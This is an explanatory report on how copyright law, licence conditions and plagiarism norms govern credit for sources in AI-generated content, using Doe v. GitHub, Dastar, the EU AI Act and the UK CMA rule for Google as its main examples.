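# Copyright, citation norms and source credit in AI-generated content

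## How generative AI uses sources, and how copying differs from plagiarism

Generative AI systems produce text, code, images or music in response to a request. Developers build them from very large collections of existing work, much of it by people who never dealt with the developer, and the output seldom names those people. Several sets of rules affect whether it should. Copyright law governs copying, licences set the terms on which authors let others copy, and professional norms, such as the citation rules of universities, govern who gets credit for words and ideas. These rules overlap, but they can lead to different answers about the same few lines.

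Suppose a programmer asks an AI coding assistant for a function that converts dates from one format to another. The assistant suggests forty lines, which pass the tests, and the programmer accepts them. The lines closely match a function in an open-source project, down to the variable names and the order of the checks. The project's author released it under the MIT licence, which lets anyone copy, change and sell the code if they keep the copyright notice and licence text with it, but the assistant's suggestion included neither.

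Under copyright, much depends on how many of the forty lines reflect the author's own choices. Anyone may use a method of converting dates, but the code written to carry it out may belong to its author if there were real alternatives. In that case the programmer's ignorance is no defence in US law, although it can lower the damages. The licence only requires keeping the notice, but the programmer cannot do that if the notice did not come with the code (the problem at issue in *Doe v. GitHub*, the lawsuit that programmers brought over the coding assistant Copilot). Professional norms depend on the setting. A student who hands in the forty lines as original work commits plagiarism, whether or not copyright covers them. In a company, few colleagues would care who first wrote a date function, though some would want a link to the original so that they can pick up later bug fixes.

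### Training sources and retrieved sources

The function reached the programmer through a series of steps that Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann (2024), in *Talkin' 'Bout AI Generation*, call the generative-AI supply chain. Someone writes a work, and someone turns it into a digital file. A developer or an outside group compiles many such files into a dataset, trains a model on it, often adjusts the model for particular tasks, and builds the model into a service. Then a user types a request. Different companies may handle different stages, and a choice at one stage limits what people can do later. If whoever compiles the dataset keeps the code but drops the licence file, everyone at later stages receives the code without the licence.

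A training source is a work that a developer uses to set a model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, before anyone queries it. During training, software has a language model predict each next word or word fragment in a passage, compares the prediction with the real text, and adjusts the parameters slightly to make the real text more probable. Adjustments from billions of passages accumulate in the same parameters, and the procedure doesn't record which passage changed which parameter, so the model contains no list of the works behind an output.

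*Attribution & AI Outputs* (2026), a brief from Creative Commons, the non-profit that publishes the CC licences, adds two practical difficulties. The same information often appears in many training documents, so it is hard to tell which of them mattered. A developer who collects pages from the web may also know only their addresses, and a single page can hold an article by one person, comments by another and pictures by a third. Publishing every address would give other developers a somewhat useful list of several million websites, but it would hardly help the programmer with the forty lines.

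Language models keep no list of their sources, but they can reproduce some training text word for word. A model stores parameters, and some passages, especially ones that recur often in the training data, shape those parameters so strongly that the model can reproduce them. Martin (2026), in *Automated plagiarism*, correctly writes that suitable prompts can draw out text verbatim, but incorrectly describes models as holding complete texts in databases. A reproduced passage has no marker of where it came from, and to the user it looks like any other output.

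A retrieved source is a document that the system fetches while answering and places in the model's input. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), a press release on a dispute over Google's Gemini chatbot, describes this technique, called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). The system gathers information from the web in real time to make its answers more accurate. For questions about current events, that information usually comes from press articles. The system can list these sources because it fetched the documents and has their addresses. If the coding assistant had found the date function by searching a public code repository, it could have shown the file, the author and the licence next to the suggestion.

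Even when a chatbot links to an article it fetched, the link accounts for only part of the answer. As Creative Commons points out, the chatbot still relies on its model to summarise the article, and whatever the model adds cannot be traced to its source. Wührl, Ruckdeschel and colleagues (2026), in *A Human-Centric Framework for Data Attribution in Large Language Models*, also distinguish training data from input context, and note that commercial services do not disclose what they trained on. For training data, "source" may mean a work that resembles the output, one that influenced it, or any work that went into the system.

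Whether developers may copy works for training without permission remains open in late 2026. Williams (2026) reported on 5 November, in *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training*, that US courts have not settled it. Two district judges found fair use in June 2025, but each ruled on the facts of one case, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records* (2026). In September, the Third Circuit ruled against a developer in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc* (2026), but that case concerned a legal search tool that was not generative AI. In the EU, Szpunar's advisory opinion to the Court of Justice, *Like Company v Google Ireland Limited* (2026), treats the questions about training as inadmissible, so the Court may leave them unanswered. This section covers outputs and credit, and none of these cases settles whom the programmer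 should credit.

### Infringement and plagiarism

Copyright infringement means using protected expression in a way that the law reserves to the right holder, such as copying or publishing it, without permission or a legal exception. A licence is a form of permission, usually with conditions. An exception is a use the law allows without permission, such as fair use in the United States or quotation in the EU. Expression covers the words, images or code an author uses to convey something. Copyright does not protect facts, ideas, methods or general style, so anyone may use them. Lemley (2024) calls this distinction between expression and ideas one of copyright's two most fundamental doctrines in *How Generative AI Turns Copyright Upside Down*. The other is substantial similarity, the test of whether one work takes enough of another's expression to infringe.

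The *Ross* case shows how little original expression copyright can require. Westlaw, a legal database, prints headnotes above judicial opinions. Each headnote is a short statement of a point of law, kept to 800 characters where possible. Nobody owns the opinions or the law in them, and Westlaw's editors generally follow the court's own language. The Third Circuit still found the headnotes creative enough for copyright. To assess copying, the trial judge had compared each of 2,830 headnotes with the opinion behind it and with a question that contractors had written to train Ross's search tool. For 2,243 of them, the judge found the question so close to the headnote and so far from the opinion that no reasonable juror could doubt the copying. A court would need a similar comparison for the date function, to separate what the task dictates from what the author chose.

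Plagiarism means presenting another's words or ideas as one's own. It breaches professional norms but need not break any law. Martin describes several forms: copying word for word, changing a few words to hide the copying, taking references from someone else's paper without opening the works cited, and putting someone else's idea in entirely new words. Frye (2026), in *Aspirational Attribution*, summarizes how this differs from copyright: "Where copyright says no, plagiarism norms say yes." Copyright readily covers verbatim copying and sometimes close paraphrase, but it does not cover ideas, and a few borrowed references will rarely raise a copyright issue.

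The norms also have exceptions that copyright lacks. A playwright can use "To be, or not to be" without naming Shakespeare, because the audience knows the line. Politicians deliver speeches that their staff wrote, and celebrities put their names to memoirs by ghostwriters. Martin calls this institutionalised plagiarism. It fits the usual definition, but hardly anyone objects. Whether a missing credit counts as misconduct therefore depends on what readers in that setting expect, which no software can determine from the text alone.

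In *Plagiarism, Copyright, and AI*, Lemley and Ouellette (2025) argue that AI makes it easier to plagiarise unknowingly. They argue that people who write with AI seldom infringe copyright, because the output rarely copies protected expression. But the system is bad at identifying the sources of the ideas it reproduces, and the user passes them on under a new name. Martin goes further and classes the language model itself as a plagiarist, calling what it does "automated plagiarism". The label draws attention to the authors whom the output fails to credit, but it is of little use as a norm, because plagiarism rules operate through shame and sanctions, which only the people who build or use the system can feel.

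Infringement and missing credit are thus separate faults, and a use can involve both, either or neither:

| | Credit given | No credit given |
|---|---|---|
| **Infringing** | A blogger gets a chatbot to reproduce a chapter of a recent novel and posts it without permission, naming the novelist and linking to the publisher. | A company puts an AI system's near-copy of an illustrator's drawing on its packaging, with no permission and no name. |
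| **Not infringing** | A historian finds an argument in an AI answer, traces it to a colleague's article, restates it in new words and cites the article. | A student submits an AI-written essay whose thesis comes from a scholar's book, in new words and with no citation. |

The blogger credited the author but still published a chapter that only the right holder may publish, so credit is not enough to make a use lawful. It is not necessary either, because the student gave no credit and broke no copyright law, though most universities would treat the essay as misconduct. The student's corner of the table also includes much blameless writing. Wührl and colleagues contrast "grass is green", for which nobody expects a reference, with newsworthy claims, which clearly need one. Most of what people ask AI systems for falls between the two.

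Attribution licences complicate the table because they make credit a condition of permission. All six CC licences require users to give appropriate credit, link to the licence and indicate any changes, and the MIT licence requires them to keep its notice. If the forty lines are protected and no exception applies, the programmer complies with the licence by keeping the notice and may infringe copyright by dropping it. Even then, the copying is lawful because the author permitted it. Crediting an author who never offered such a licence does not give the user permission to copy.

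### What credit is for

Credit means naming the work or person that an output draws on. It differs from provenance, which is information about where a piece of data came from, such as the address and date of a download. A developer can keep complete provenance records without showing users any credit. Credit also differs from a label that marks a work as AI-generated. If the programmer notes in the project's history that an assistant wrote the date function, colleagues know to check it carefully, but the note doesn't credit the original author or supply the missing MIT notice.

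Universities and journals have put much of their effort into labels that disclose AI use. Lemley and Ouellette consider these labels insufficient because the people whose ideas the system returned still go unnamed. *Plagiarism, Copyright, and AI* also argues that a rule requiring only disclosure treats a writer who used AI to fix typos the same as one whose thesis and text came largely from the machine.

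How much it matters that a source goes unnamed depends on what credit is for, and one purpose is to reward creators. Creative Commons cites research in which creators sometimes valued credit above payment. Wührl and colleagues argue that a blanket licence fee could pay creators without anyone tracing individual outputs, but that writers can become known as experts only if their work carries their names. Frye doubts that credit motivates scholars much, because most scholarship is never cited and academics have more pressing reasons to publish, such as getting a job and then tenure. Frye adds that plagiarism norms have existed for some two thousand years, so their defenders should be able to produce evidence that the norms increase the supply of scholarship.

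That objection to the incentive argument is fair, but it does not affect the argument from verification. A reader cannot check an AI summary of several news reports without knowing which reports it summarizes, whatever the journalists' reasons for writing them. Frye treats the benefit to readers as learning who owns an idea. This is too narrow, because a reader who looks up a cited experiment usually wants to know whether the numbers are right.

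Credit also helps people find the original, which matters even when nobody doubts the answer. A researcher can try to reproduce a result using the materials a paper names, and a listener can find the musicians who influenced a song. The programmer can find the open-source project, where the author may have fixed a bug in the date function since the model's training ended.

Many websites earn money from visitors, through advertising or subscriptions, and links bring those visitors. An AI answer can name its source correctly and still bring very few because, as Wührl and colleagues observe, a user who has the answer may see no reason to open the page. They cite reports that human visits to original sites have fallen compared with ordinary web search. Such a link helps the occasional reader who wants to check a claim but does little for the publisher who paid for the reporting.

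## When copyright law requires a source to be named

Copyright law has no general rule that an AI system, its developer or its user must name the works behind an output. A few narrower rules do require a name under certain conditions, and most of them matter only if the output contains someone's protected expression. Suppose a chatbot draws on a historian's recent book about lighthouses without naming the historian. The law treats the output differently depending on whether it reproduces a paragraph of the book word for word, explains the book's main argument in new words, or describes a railway station in the historian's style without borrowing a sentence.

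### The moral right of attribution

Moral rights protect an author's personal connection with a work, separately from the right to earn money from it. Article 6bis of the Berne Convention, the main international copyright treaty, gives authors the right to claim authorship of their work, even after they transfer the copyright. If a historian has signed the copyright in a book over to a publisher, the publisher decides who may copy it, but the historian can still object when someone prints a chapter without the historian's name.

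The scope of the right depends on the country. *Who Owns the Output?* (Mezzi, Mertzani and colleagues, 2025) points out that Article 6bis sets a minimum duration and leaves nearly everything else to national law. It cites Bulgaria's right as exceptionally wide because it applies to any use of a work. The UK also has a right of attribution, but the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988 excludes computer programs from it, so the programmer who wrote the forty-line date function could not use that right to demand a credit.

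Countries face only weak international pressure to strengthen these rights. As Mezzi and colleagues note, the World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property (TRIPS) leaves out Article 6bis, so governments cannot use the WTO's dispute procedure against a country that protects attribution poorly.

### The quotation exception

Article 10 of the Berne Convention allows people to quote without permission from a work that has lawfully been made public, if the quotation follows fair practice and is no longer than its purpose justifies. Article 10(3) requires them to name the source, and the author if the author's name appears on the work.

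Article 5(3)(d) of *Directive 2001/29/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2001) allows EU countries to adopt a similar exception for quotation "for purposes such as criticism or review", with the same limits on length and fairness. The person quoting must indicate the source, including the author's name, "unless this turns out to be impossible". The exceptions for teaching and for reporting current events have nearly the same condition.

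The duty to name the source applies only to people who rely on this exception. Someone who quotes without naming the source loses the exception, and the copying infringes copyright unless the right holder agreed or another exception applies. If the copied words are too few or too ordinary for copyright to protect, the person needs no exception, so this rule does not require credit.

A developer might argue that naming the source is impossible because the model keeps no list of its sources. This argument fails for a retrieved source. It is slightly stronger for a paragraph that the model memorised in training, but software can search the web or the training data for an exact match, so a court might well decide that finding the source was possible, though expensive.

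The developer would first have to show that the output is a quotation. According to Wolters Kluwer's *All you need is dialogue*, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) required something like a dialogue between the new work and the work it quotes in *Pelham I*, a case about music sampling. A chatbot that presents the historian's paragraph as part of its own explanation is not commenting on the book or replying to it. Naming the historian underneath would make the answer more honest but probably wouldn't make it a quotation.

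The source must also be lawfully public. The CJEU held in *Spiegel Online v Volker Beck* (2019) that the work must have reached the public in its specific form with the right holder's authorisation, or under a licence or statutory permission. A paragraph from a leaked draft of the lighthouse book would fail this condition even with a perfect citation.

### The narrow position in the United States

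American law has no separate quotation exception, so people who quote rely on fair use. None of the four statutory fair use factors concerns credit. The closest thing to a moral right of attribution is the Visual Artists Rights Act, codified as *17 U.S.C. §106A. Rights of certain authors to attribution and integrity*. It lets artists claim authorship of a "work of visual art" they created and stop others from using their names on visual art they did not create.

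The definition of visual art leaves out most artists. Geddes explains in *The New Art Forgers* that it covers paintings, drawings, prints and sculptures in editions of at most 200 signed copies, and photographs made only for exhibition. Magazine illustrators fall outside it. So do painters who object to mass-produced copies, because the copies must meet the same definition. An AI-generated image posted online will almost never qualify.

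Authors could once also seek credit through trademark law. Section 43(a) of the Lanham Act, the federal trademark statute, prohibits a "false designation of origin" for goods and services, and courts allowed authors to sue under it when someone sold their work under another name. The U.S. Supreme Court largely ended such suits in *Dastar Corp. v. Twentieth Century Fox Film Corp.* (2003). Dastar had edited an out-of-copyright television series about the Second World War and sold it on video as its own product. The Court held that section 43(a) does not prevent "the unaccredited copying of a work", because the "origin" of a videotape is the company that produced the tape, regardless of who created the pictures on it.

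Justice Scalia used the film *Carmen Jones* to explain the worry behind the ruling. If trademark law required credit for origins, anyone selling the film after its copyright expired might have to name the studio, Oscar Hammerstein II for the musical, Bizet for the opera and Mérimée for the novel. Scalia compared this to a search for the source of the Nile. *In a Trademark Case, The Supreme Court Recognizes That Art Flows* (Sunder, 2003) summarises the holding as applying to works whose copyright has ended. Geddes reads it more broadly, as barring claims by creators of intangible works in general. On either reading, section 43(a) gives the historian no right to a credit in a chatbot's answer. This is one reason American plaintiffs now rely on licence terms and on section 1202, the provision on copyright notices.

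### The rules applied to three outputs

The lighthouse book gives these results:

| | Reproduced paragraph | Argument in new words | New passage in the same style |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Moral right of attribution** | Usually applies where national law grants it | Applies only if protected expression survives the rewording | Does not apply |
| **EU quotation exception** | Requires the name, if the answer counts as a quotation | Not needed for ideas alone | Not needed for style alone |
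| **US visual artists' right** | Does not cover books | Does not cover books | Does not cover books |
| **US trademark law after *Dastar*** | No duty to name | No duty to name | No duty to name |

Paraphrase is the hardest case. Mezzi and colleagues observe that national attribution rights commonly cover adaptations that draw substantially on the original. A condensed version that follows the historian's chapters scene by scene could therefore need a credit in some countries. A short account of the argument, which is what most users want from a chatbot, would not need one.

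An AI output that imitates an author's style can also borrow protected details, such as a character or a few bars of a tune. In the EU, the exception for caricature, parody and pastiche may then apply, and it does not require the source to be named. The CJEU interpreted this exception in April 2026 in *Pelham II*, the latest ruling in the sampling dispute. According to IPPT's case-law summary, *CJEU* (2026), pastiche covers works that evoke an existing work, differ noticeably from it and engage with it in a recognisable artistic dialogue, for example by openly imitating its style. The pastiche need only be recognisable to someone who knows the original.

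The exception does not cover concealed copying, as Wolters Kluwer notes, so it depends on how open the imitation is. A label with the artist's name might help show openness, but it is not a legal requirement. The Court also rejected any test of subjective intention, and *From Sampling to Generative AI* suggests that the ruling may have far-reaching effects on AI outputs. Users could benefit because they would not have to prove what they intended when they wrote the prompt. The output would still have to engage with the original, which a generic picture containing a borrowed character may not do.

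### Why a training summary does not credit an output

The EU AI Act also deals with sources, but at the level of the whole model. Kochetkov (2026), in *Governing Copyright Responsibly in the Era of Generative AI*, describes the Act's two copyright duties for providers of general-purpose models. Article 53(1)(c) requires a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including a way to identify and respect opt-outs, the usually machine-readable statements by which right holders reserve their works from text and data mining. Article 53(1)(d) requires providers to publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the content they used for training. The duties apply to models that reached the EU market from 2 August 2025, while providers of older models have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

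The summary is meant to help right holders enforce their rights, for instance by checking whether a developer respected an opt-out. Readers cannot use it to trace a particular answer to its sources, because the provider writes one summary of the training data as a whole for a model that may produce billions of answers. The summary also does not cover pages that the system fetches after training.

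A longer list would not solve this. In March 2026 the European Parliament passed a non-binding resolution calling for an itemised list of every protected work that developers use in training and retrieval. Even that list would not connect the lighthouse book to a particular answer. The only exception would be an unusually narrow model, such as the one Geddes describes, which a developer called 5you trained on the drawings of the Korean illustrator Kim Jung Gi and released three days after Gi's death in 2022. A notice about that training set would identify the source of the style in every image.

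The nearest thing to a legal duty to credit sources in AI answers comes from UK competition law and applies only to Google. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) imposed it in its *Notice under Section 19(1) of the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act*, issued on 3 June 2026. Google must take reasonable steps to attribute web publishers' content clearly and accurately in its AI search features, and it must give users a clear way to reach the original. The CMA's *Publisher conduct requirement* (2026) adds that Google must explain how publishers can report a missing or inaccurate credit. The duty took effect on 3 December 2026.

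Google's use of a publisher's content triggers this duty, whether or not the answer copies protected expression. If Google's AI Overviews paraphrased an article about the lighthouse book, the duty would apply as it would to a quotation, so it also covers borrowing that copyright doesn't restrict. The duty is otherwise narrow, applying only to AI features inside Google's search engine when they serve users in the UK, and not to the separate Gemini assistant. Google may also take "design aesthetics" and the wider user experience into account. Outsiders will find it hard to judge the quality of the credits because, as Kochetkov points out, the CMA relies on confidential reports and on figures that Google supplies.

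### Kochetkov's search for a duty to credit authors

Kochetkov examined 40 laws, bills, court rulings and policy documents from 2019 to June 2026 to see how they protect authors whose works developers use to train AI. Fourteen came from the US, eleven from the EU, seven from the UK, two from China and six from international bodies. Before reading them, Kochetkov drew up eight categories from research on responsible innovation, such as transparency, inclusion and the distribution of responsibility, and then marked each passage that fitted one or more of them. The 835 marked passages received 1,337 labels.

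None of the 40 documents creates a general duty, owed to authors, to acknowledge the use of their works in AI training, but several require or propose related disclosures. California's Assembly Bill 2013 requires developers to publish summaries of their datasets. In Congress, the pending TRAIN Act would let copyright owners subpoena records that identify their works, and the pending CLEAR Act would require notices about individual works in a public database. Chinese rules require labels on AI-generated content but no credit for its sources.

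Kochetkov also found that no document applies moral rights to training, although the UK government's report on copyright and AI mentions that authors have them. This gap affects the many writers and musicians who no longer own their copyright. Article 6bis was written for authors in that position, but the TRAIN and CLEAR bills would give information to copyright owners, so a novelist who transferred everything to a publisher may get none.

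Kochetkov coded the documents without a second reader to check the labels. This weakens comparisons such as transparency's share of the labels, which was 13.2% for the EU and 13.8% for the US. The lack of a second reader matters less for the main finding, because a single statute with such a duty would refute it, and Kochetkov has published the coded data for others to check. However, the selection of documents was not exhaustive, so the study could have missed a rule in another country.

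Kochetkov's definition of the duty limits the study's finding more than the coding does. It excludes moral rights in the work itself and rules about citing sources in outputs. The study is therefore good evidence that lawmakers have not required developers to acknowledge authors whose work is used for training. It leaves open whether a chatbot must name a historian when it reproduces a paragraph of the historian's work, which depends on the rules on quotation and moral rights.

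### False credit

An AI system can also name a source that had nothing to do with the output. It may invent a news story and attribute it to a real newspaper, much as chatbots invent academic references. Contracts don't reliably prevent such errors. Geddes cites research in which ChatGPT frequently credited passages to the wrong publisher, even when the publisher had a licensing deal with OpenAI that required proper credit.

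Copyright offers a publisher little protection against an article that AI invents and attributes to it, because the article copies nothing. The publisher's objection is to the use of its name, and in US litigation this has led to claims of trademark dilution. Dilution means weakening or tarnishing a famous mark, and the owner can sue even if nobody is confused. Ziff Davis, which publishes Mashable, CNET and PCMag, brought such a claim against OpenAI, alleging that OpenAI's models put the names of Ziff Davis titles on content those titles had not published.

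On 15 December 2025 Judge Stein, of the federal district court in Manhattan, let the dilution claim proceed for Mashable only, because it was the only name in the complaint that Ziff Davis had plausibly shown to be famous. Judges assume at this stage that the allegations are true, so the ruling does not establish that OpenAI diluted any trademark. The fame requirement means that a national brand may be able to use the claim, but a local newspaper or a freelance reporter whose name appears on an invented story almost certainly can't.

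Images raise the same problem when a generator reproduces a watermark. Getty Images marks its preview photographs with its name, and some early versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion produced pictures with garbled Getty or iStock watermarks. In November 2025 the High Court in London found that these watermarks infringed trade marks in a small number of cases, and the judge stressed how limited the finding was. Kochetkov recounts that Getty dropped its copyright claim about training because it had no evidence that the training took place in the UK, and that the court held that the model's weights were not an infringing copy.

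The watermark is an odd credit because it correctly suggests that Getty's pictures were in the training data but also wrongly suggests that Getty supplied the new picture. A viewer can't tell the correct suggestion from the wrong one. A trademark claim also doesn't help the photographers whose pictures were used to train the model to reproduce the watermark, since the mark belongs to the agency.

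Individual artists face false credit too. Geddes reports that the illustrator Tomer Hanuka found 400 images in his style for sale under his name on a marketplace for digital collectibles. Geddes thinks American law gives artists no remedy in such cases, but this may be too pessimistic, because some courts still hear claims that a seller falsely implied an artist's endorsement. British law is simpler because it gives people a separate right to object when someone falsely presents them as the author of a work.

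### Arguments for and against a statutory right

Geddes argues that artists managed without a strong legal right because they had other protections. Few people could imitate a distinctive style well, and creative communities punished those who took credit for others' work. Image generators remove the first protection, since they can produce a picture in about 30 seconds that resembles a scene Studio Ghibli's animators spent 15 months on. They also weaken the second, though colleagues can still shame the person who publishes the picture. This is a good argument for some legal change.

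The main objection to a duty to credit influence is the one Scalia raised about the Nile. Geddes imagines that Kim Jung Gi had an assistant, Inok, who learned to paint exactly like Gi but copied no particular drawing. Most people would hesitate to make Inok name Gi on every canvas, so supporters of the duty would have to explain why a model's user is different. Judges would also have to trace influences that historians still dispute, such as the influence of African American musicians on country music. Geddes concludes that such a general duty would expose creators to almost unlimited liability.

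To limit such a duty, Geddes considers requiring disclosure only when one owner's works make up more than half of a training set, but points out a flaw in this threshold. When Geddes asked Anthropic's chatbot Claude to explain the theory of contextual integrity, Claude did not name Helen Nissenbaum, the philosopher who developed it. Her writing is a tiny part of any large training set, yet the answer depended on it entirely. The threshold would cover the model of Gi's drawings but miss nearly every case in which a general chatbot repeats one scholar's idea.

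A uniform federal right of attribution could also upset existing customs. Hollywood writers negotiate screen credits through their guild, and speechwriters expect no credit at all. Geddes therefore proposes something narrower, while still considering a federal right desirable in principle. Congress would reverse *Dastar* so that copyright owners could again sue over false designations of authorship, and would require developers to disclose training data, as the EU does. Another reason for the narrower proposal is that Geddes thinks Congress is more likely to amend a trademark statute than to create a new moral right.

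Geddes's plan would give Hanuka a claim against whoever sold the 400 images. It would do less for the historian, whose problem is a missing name. It could also create a difficulty that the *Dastar* justices foresaw, in which a seller could be sued either for leaving a creator out or for naming the creator in a way that implies approval. A chatbot that adds names on weak evidence would face the second risk.

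A duty to name sources would avoid most of these objections if it covered only text that an output reproduces and documents that the system fetched, because someone can then identify the source and check the credit. The CMA's rule for Google already imposes roughly this duty for fetched documents. Neither that rule nor a wider version would help Kim Jung Gi's heirs, who object to images that copy no single drawing and come from a model that retrieves nothing.

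## Licences and copyright notices that require credit

Copyright law gives historians and programmers few general rights to credit, but they can require it in a licence, as open-source programmers and Wikipedia contributors routinely do. Section 1202 of the US copyright statute also penalises some people who remove an author's name or licence notice from a work. In September 2026, a federal appeals court rejected programmers' attempt to apply that section to AI-generated code.

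### How a licence makes credit a condition

If an author allows copying only with credit, someone who copies the work without giving credit has no permission to copy it. *Jacobsen v. Katzer*, a US appeals ruling from 2008, established this for open-source software. Robert Jacobsen managed a project that released free code for controlling model trains, and a company copied files from it without the authors' names or the notices that the licence required. The company argued that it had at most broken a promise, but the court treated the credit terms as conditions, so Jacobsen could sue for copyright infringement even though the code was free.

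American lawyers distinguish licence conditions from covenants, which are promises whose breach supports only a contract claim. Judge Tigar of the Northern District of California applied this distinction to AI in *Order Granting in Part Denying in Part Motions to Dismiss* (2024), a ruling in *Doe v. GitHub*. He thought the credit terms of six common software licences, including MIT and the GNU General Public License (GPL), were probably conditions. He also held that when someone breaks a condition, the author may sue for either infringement or breach of contract.

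The licences ask for different things. The table uses version 3 of the GPL and version 4.0 of the Creative Commons licences:

| Licence | What the copier must keep or pass on | Duty to mark changes | Terms for a modified version |
|---|---|---|---|
| **MIT** | Copyright notice and licence text, in all copies or "substantial portions" | None | Any terms, if the original notice stays |
| **GPL** | Copyright and licence notices, the full licence text, and access to the source code | Yes, with a date | The whole work must be under the GPL |
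| **CC BY** | Creator's name, notices and a link to the work, where the author supplied them, plus a link to the licence | Yes | Any terms that still let others comply with CC BY |
| **CC BY-SA** | The same as CC BY | Yes | The same licence or a compatible one |

The GPL and CC BY-SA are share-alike licences, which programmers often call copyleft. Anyone who publishes a modified version must license it on the same terms. For a company that sells software, this is a far heavier burden than giving credit, because distributing a product with forty lines of added GPL code could oblige the company to release the product's source code.

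Creative Commons licences give users more freedom over the form of the credit. Users may provide it "in any reasonable manner" that suits the medium, means and context, which may include linking to a page with the required information. A film can give credit in its closing titles, and a podcast can do so in its episode notes. A chatbot that reproduces a CC BY paragraph could probably link to the paragraph's author and licence below the answer. A general list of the websites in the training data would be much harder to defend as reasonable.

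The MIT licence has no such clause. It requires the notice itself, although a few lines from a large project arguably fall short of the "substantial portions" that trigger this duty. Under CC 4.0, a breach ends the permission automatically, but the user regains it by fixing the problem within 30 days of discovering it. The GPL has a similar but more complicated grace period, and MIT has none.

### When the condition does not apply

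These conditions bind only people who need the author's permission. The CC licences state that users need not follow the licence where an exception to copyright covers the use. The GPL likewise acknowledges fair use. If copyright does not protect the forty lines, anyone may also copy them without the MIT notice.

The same limit applies to training. A developer in the EU who copies a CC BY article under the text and data mining exception does not have to credit the author for that copy, and neither does a developer in the US whose training is fair use. If the model later reproduces three paragraphs of the article for a user, that is a separate act. It may need permission even if the training did not, and the licence's credit requirement can then apply.

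Whether share-alike terms apply to a trained model depends on whether the model is an adaptation (roughly what US law calls a derivative work) of the works it was trained on. People who think it is an adaptation point out that training computes the model's parameters from the licensed works, and that some models can reproduce parts of those works almost exactly. On that view, a developer who published a model trained on Wikipedia would have to license it under CC BY-SA.

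Developers reply that an adaptation must contain protected expression from the original, and that a model's parameters mostly record patterns across millions of works. *Beyond Infringement* (Bersh, 2026), a student note in the *Stanford Law Review*, quotes the law professor Bruce Boyden, who writes that training "scrambles the plaintiff's works into a disparate set of associated data points". Courts have disagreed with each other. The High Court in London held in the Getty case that a model's weights were not an infringing copy, while a Munich court ruled days later, in November 2025, that song lyrics memorised in OpenAI's models were copies.

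The Munich approach fits the technology better for passages that a model can reproduce, but it doesn't make the whole model an adaptation of every file in the training data. Treating the whole model that way would also make compliance impossible. Version 2 of the GPL and the Apache licence, for instance, impose incompatible terms, so nobody could lawfully publish a single work adapted from code under both. Even if a court accepted this broader reading, a company that keeps its model on its own servers and sells access to it would not trigger the GPL's main duties, which begin only when someone passes on a copy of the program.

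Each output has to be compared with the original separately. The near-copy of the date function could be a copy or an adaptation, depending on how much changed. The programmers in *Doe v. GitHub* went further and complained of "a modified copy that recreates the same algorithm", according to the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024). That complaint is too broad if the two versions share only the algorithm, because a licence condition cannot attach to an unprotected method.

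Creative Commons responded to these gaps in June 2025 by proposing CC signals, machine-readable statements of how the steward of a collection wants AI developers to behave. The four proposed options were credit, a contribution to the steward, a contribution to the wider community that produced the material, and openness of the resulting AI system. A steward who chooses the credit signal asks for acknowledgement suited to the method, means and context of the use, so the signal can cover training that needs no licence. But Creative Commons presented the signals mainly as a way to build social norms, and a developer who ignores one may face no legal claim.

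Websites use a file called robots.txt to tell automated crawlers which pages to leave alone. According to Sookman's *Ziff Davis v OpenAI*, Judge Stein held in December 2025 that ignoring such a file does not breach the US federal ban on circumventing technical protections. A credit signal is a comparable kind of instruction, so ignoring one would probably not breach the ban either, though a court in the EU might treat the signal as an opt-out from text and data mining.

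### What section 1202 prohibits

Congress passed the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) in 1998 because the internet had made exact copying easy. Section 1202 of the Act protects copyright management information (CMI), which is the name, title, notice and licence terms attached to a work. Examples include the MIT notice at the top of a source file and a link to a CC licence.

The programmers' *Appellants' Opening Brief* (2025) sets out the two relevant prohibitions. Under section 1202(b)(1), nobody may "intentionally remove or alter any copyright management information" (CMI) without authority from the owner or the law. Section 1202(b)(3) forbids distributing works or copies of works while knowing that someone removed or altered their CMI without authority.

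Both also require the person to know, or in a civil case have reasonable grounds to know, that the act will "induce, enable, facilitate, or conceal an infringement". The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, interpreted this requirement in *Stevens v. Corelogic* (2018), a case about software that stripped data from estate agents' photographs. The photographers lost because they had no evidence that the missing data made future infringement likely. The programmer who accepted the date function would have a simple defence, because the suggestion came without a notice. The programmer removed nothing and had no reason to think anyone else had.

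A court can award between $2,500 and $25,000 for each violation, even if the owner cannot prove a loss. The programmers cited GitHub's finding that about 1 percent of Copilot's suggestions may contain snippets longer than about 150 characters that match training code. From this, they estimated at least tens of thousands of violations. Damages for 20,000 violations would total between $50 million and $500 million. Such totals depend on how courts count violations, and Bersh cites criticism of one court that wanted to count every view of a video as a violation.

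A section 1202 claim also avoids some obstacles of an ordinary copyright suit. The *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation and Public Knowledge* (2025), from two digital rights groups, points out that claimants need not have registered the work. Crusey writes in *Section 1202(b) and AI* (2025) that plaintiffs seldom used the section before the recent suits against AI developers.

### *Doe v. GitHub*

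In November 2022 a group of anonymous programmers sued GitHub, its owner Microsoft, and OpenAI. They had published code on GitHub under licences that required credit. The defendants used public GitHub code to train Codex, an OpenAI model, and Copilot, the assistant built on it. The programmers claimed that the two tools reproduced their code without its notices, in breach of section 1202(b) and of the licences. They did not sue for copyright infringement.

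The first examples from the programmers suing over Copilot were weak, and none came from their own code. One was a function called isPrime. In a motion that HackerNoon reposted, the defence stressed that the programmers themselves had described Copilot's version as "substantially similar" to a function in a JavaScript textbook. Judge Tigar let the section 1202(b) claims proceed in 2023, but only for an injunction, because the programmers had not shown a past injury that would support damages.

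The programmers then tried Copilot on their own files, and three got close matches. According to the Northern District of California's January 2024 order, Doe 2 entered the first few lines of a GPL-licensed file, including a function name. Copilot's continuation matched the original apart from a few cosmetic differences in wording. Doe 5 entered one complete software test and the name of the next, and Copilot allegedly supplied the second test word for word. Doe 1's example came from an MIT-licensed file with features that allegedly appear in no other file on GitHub.

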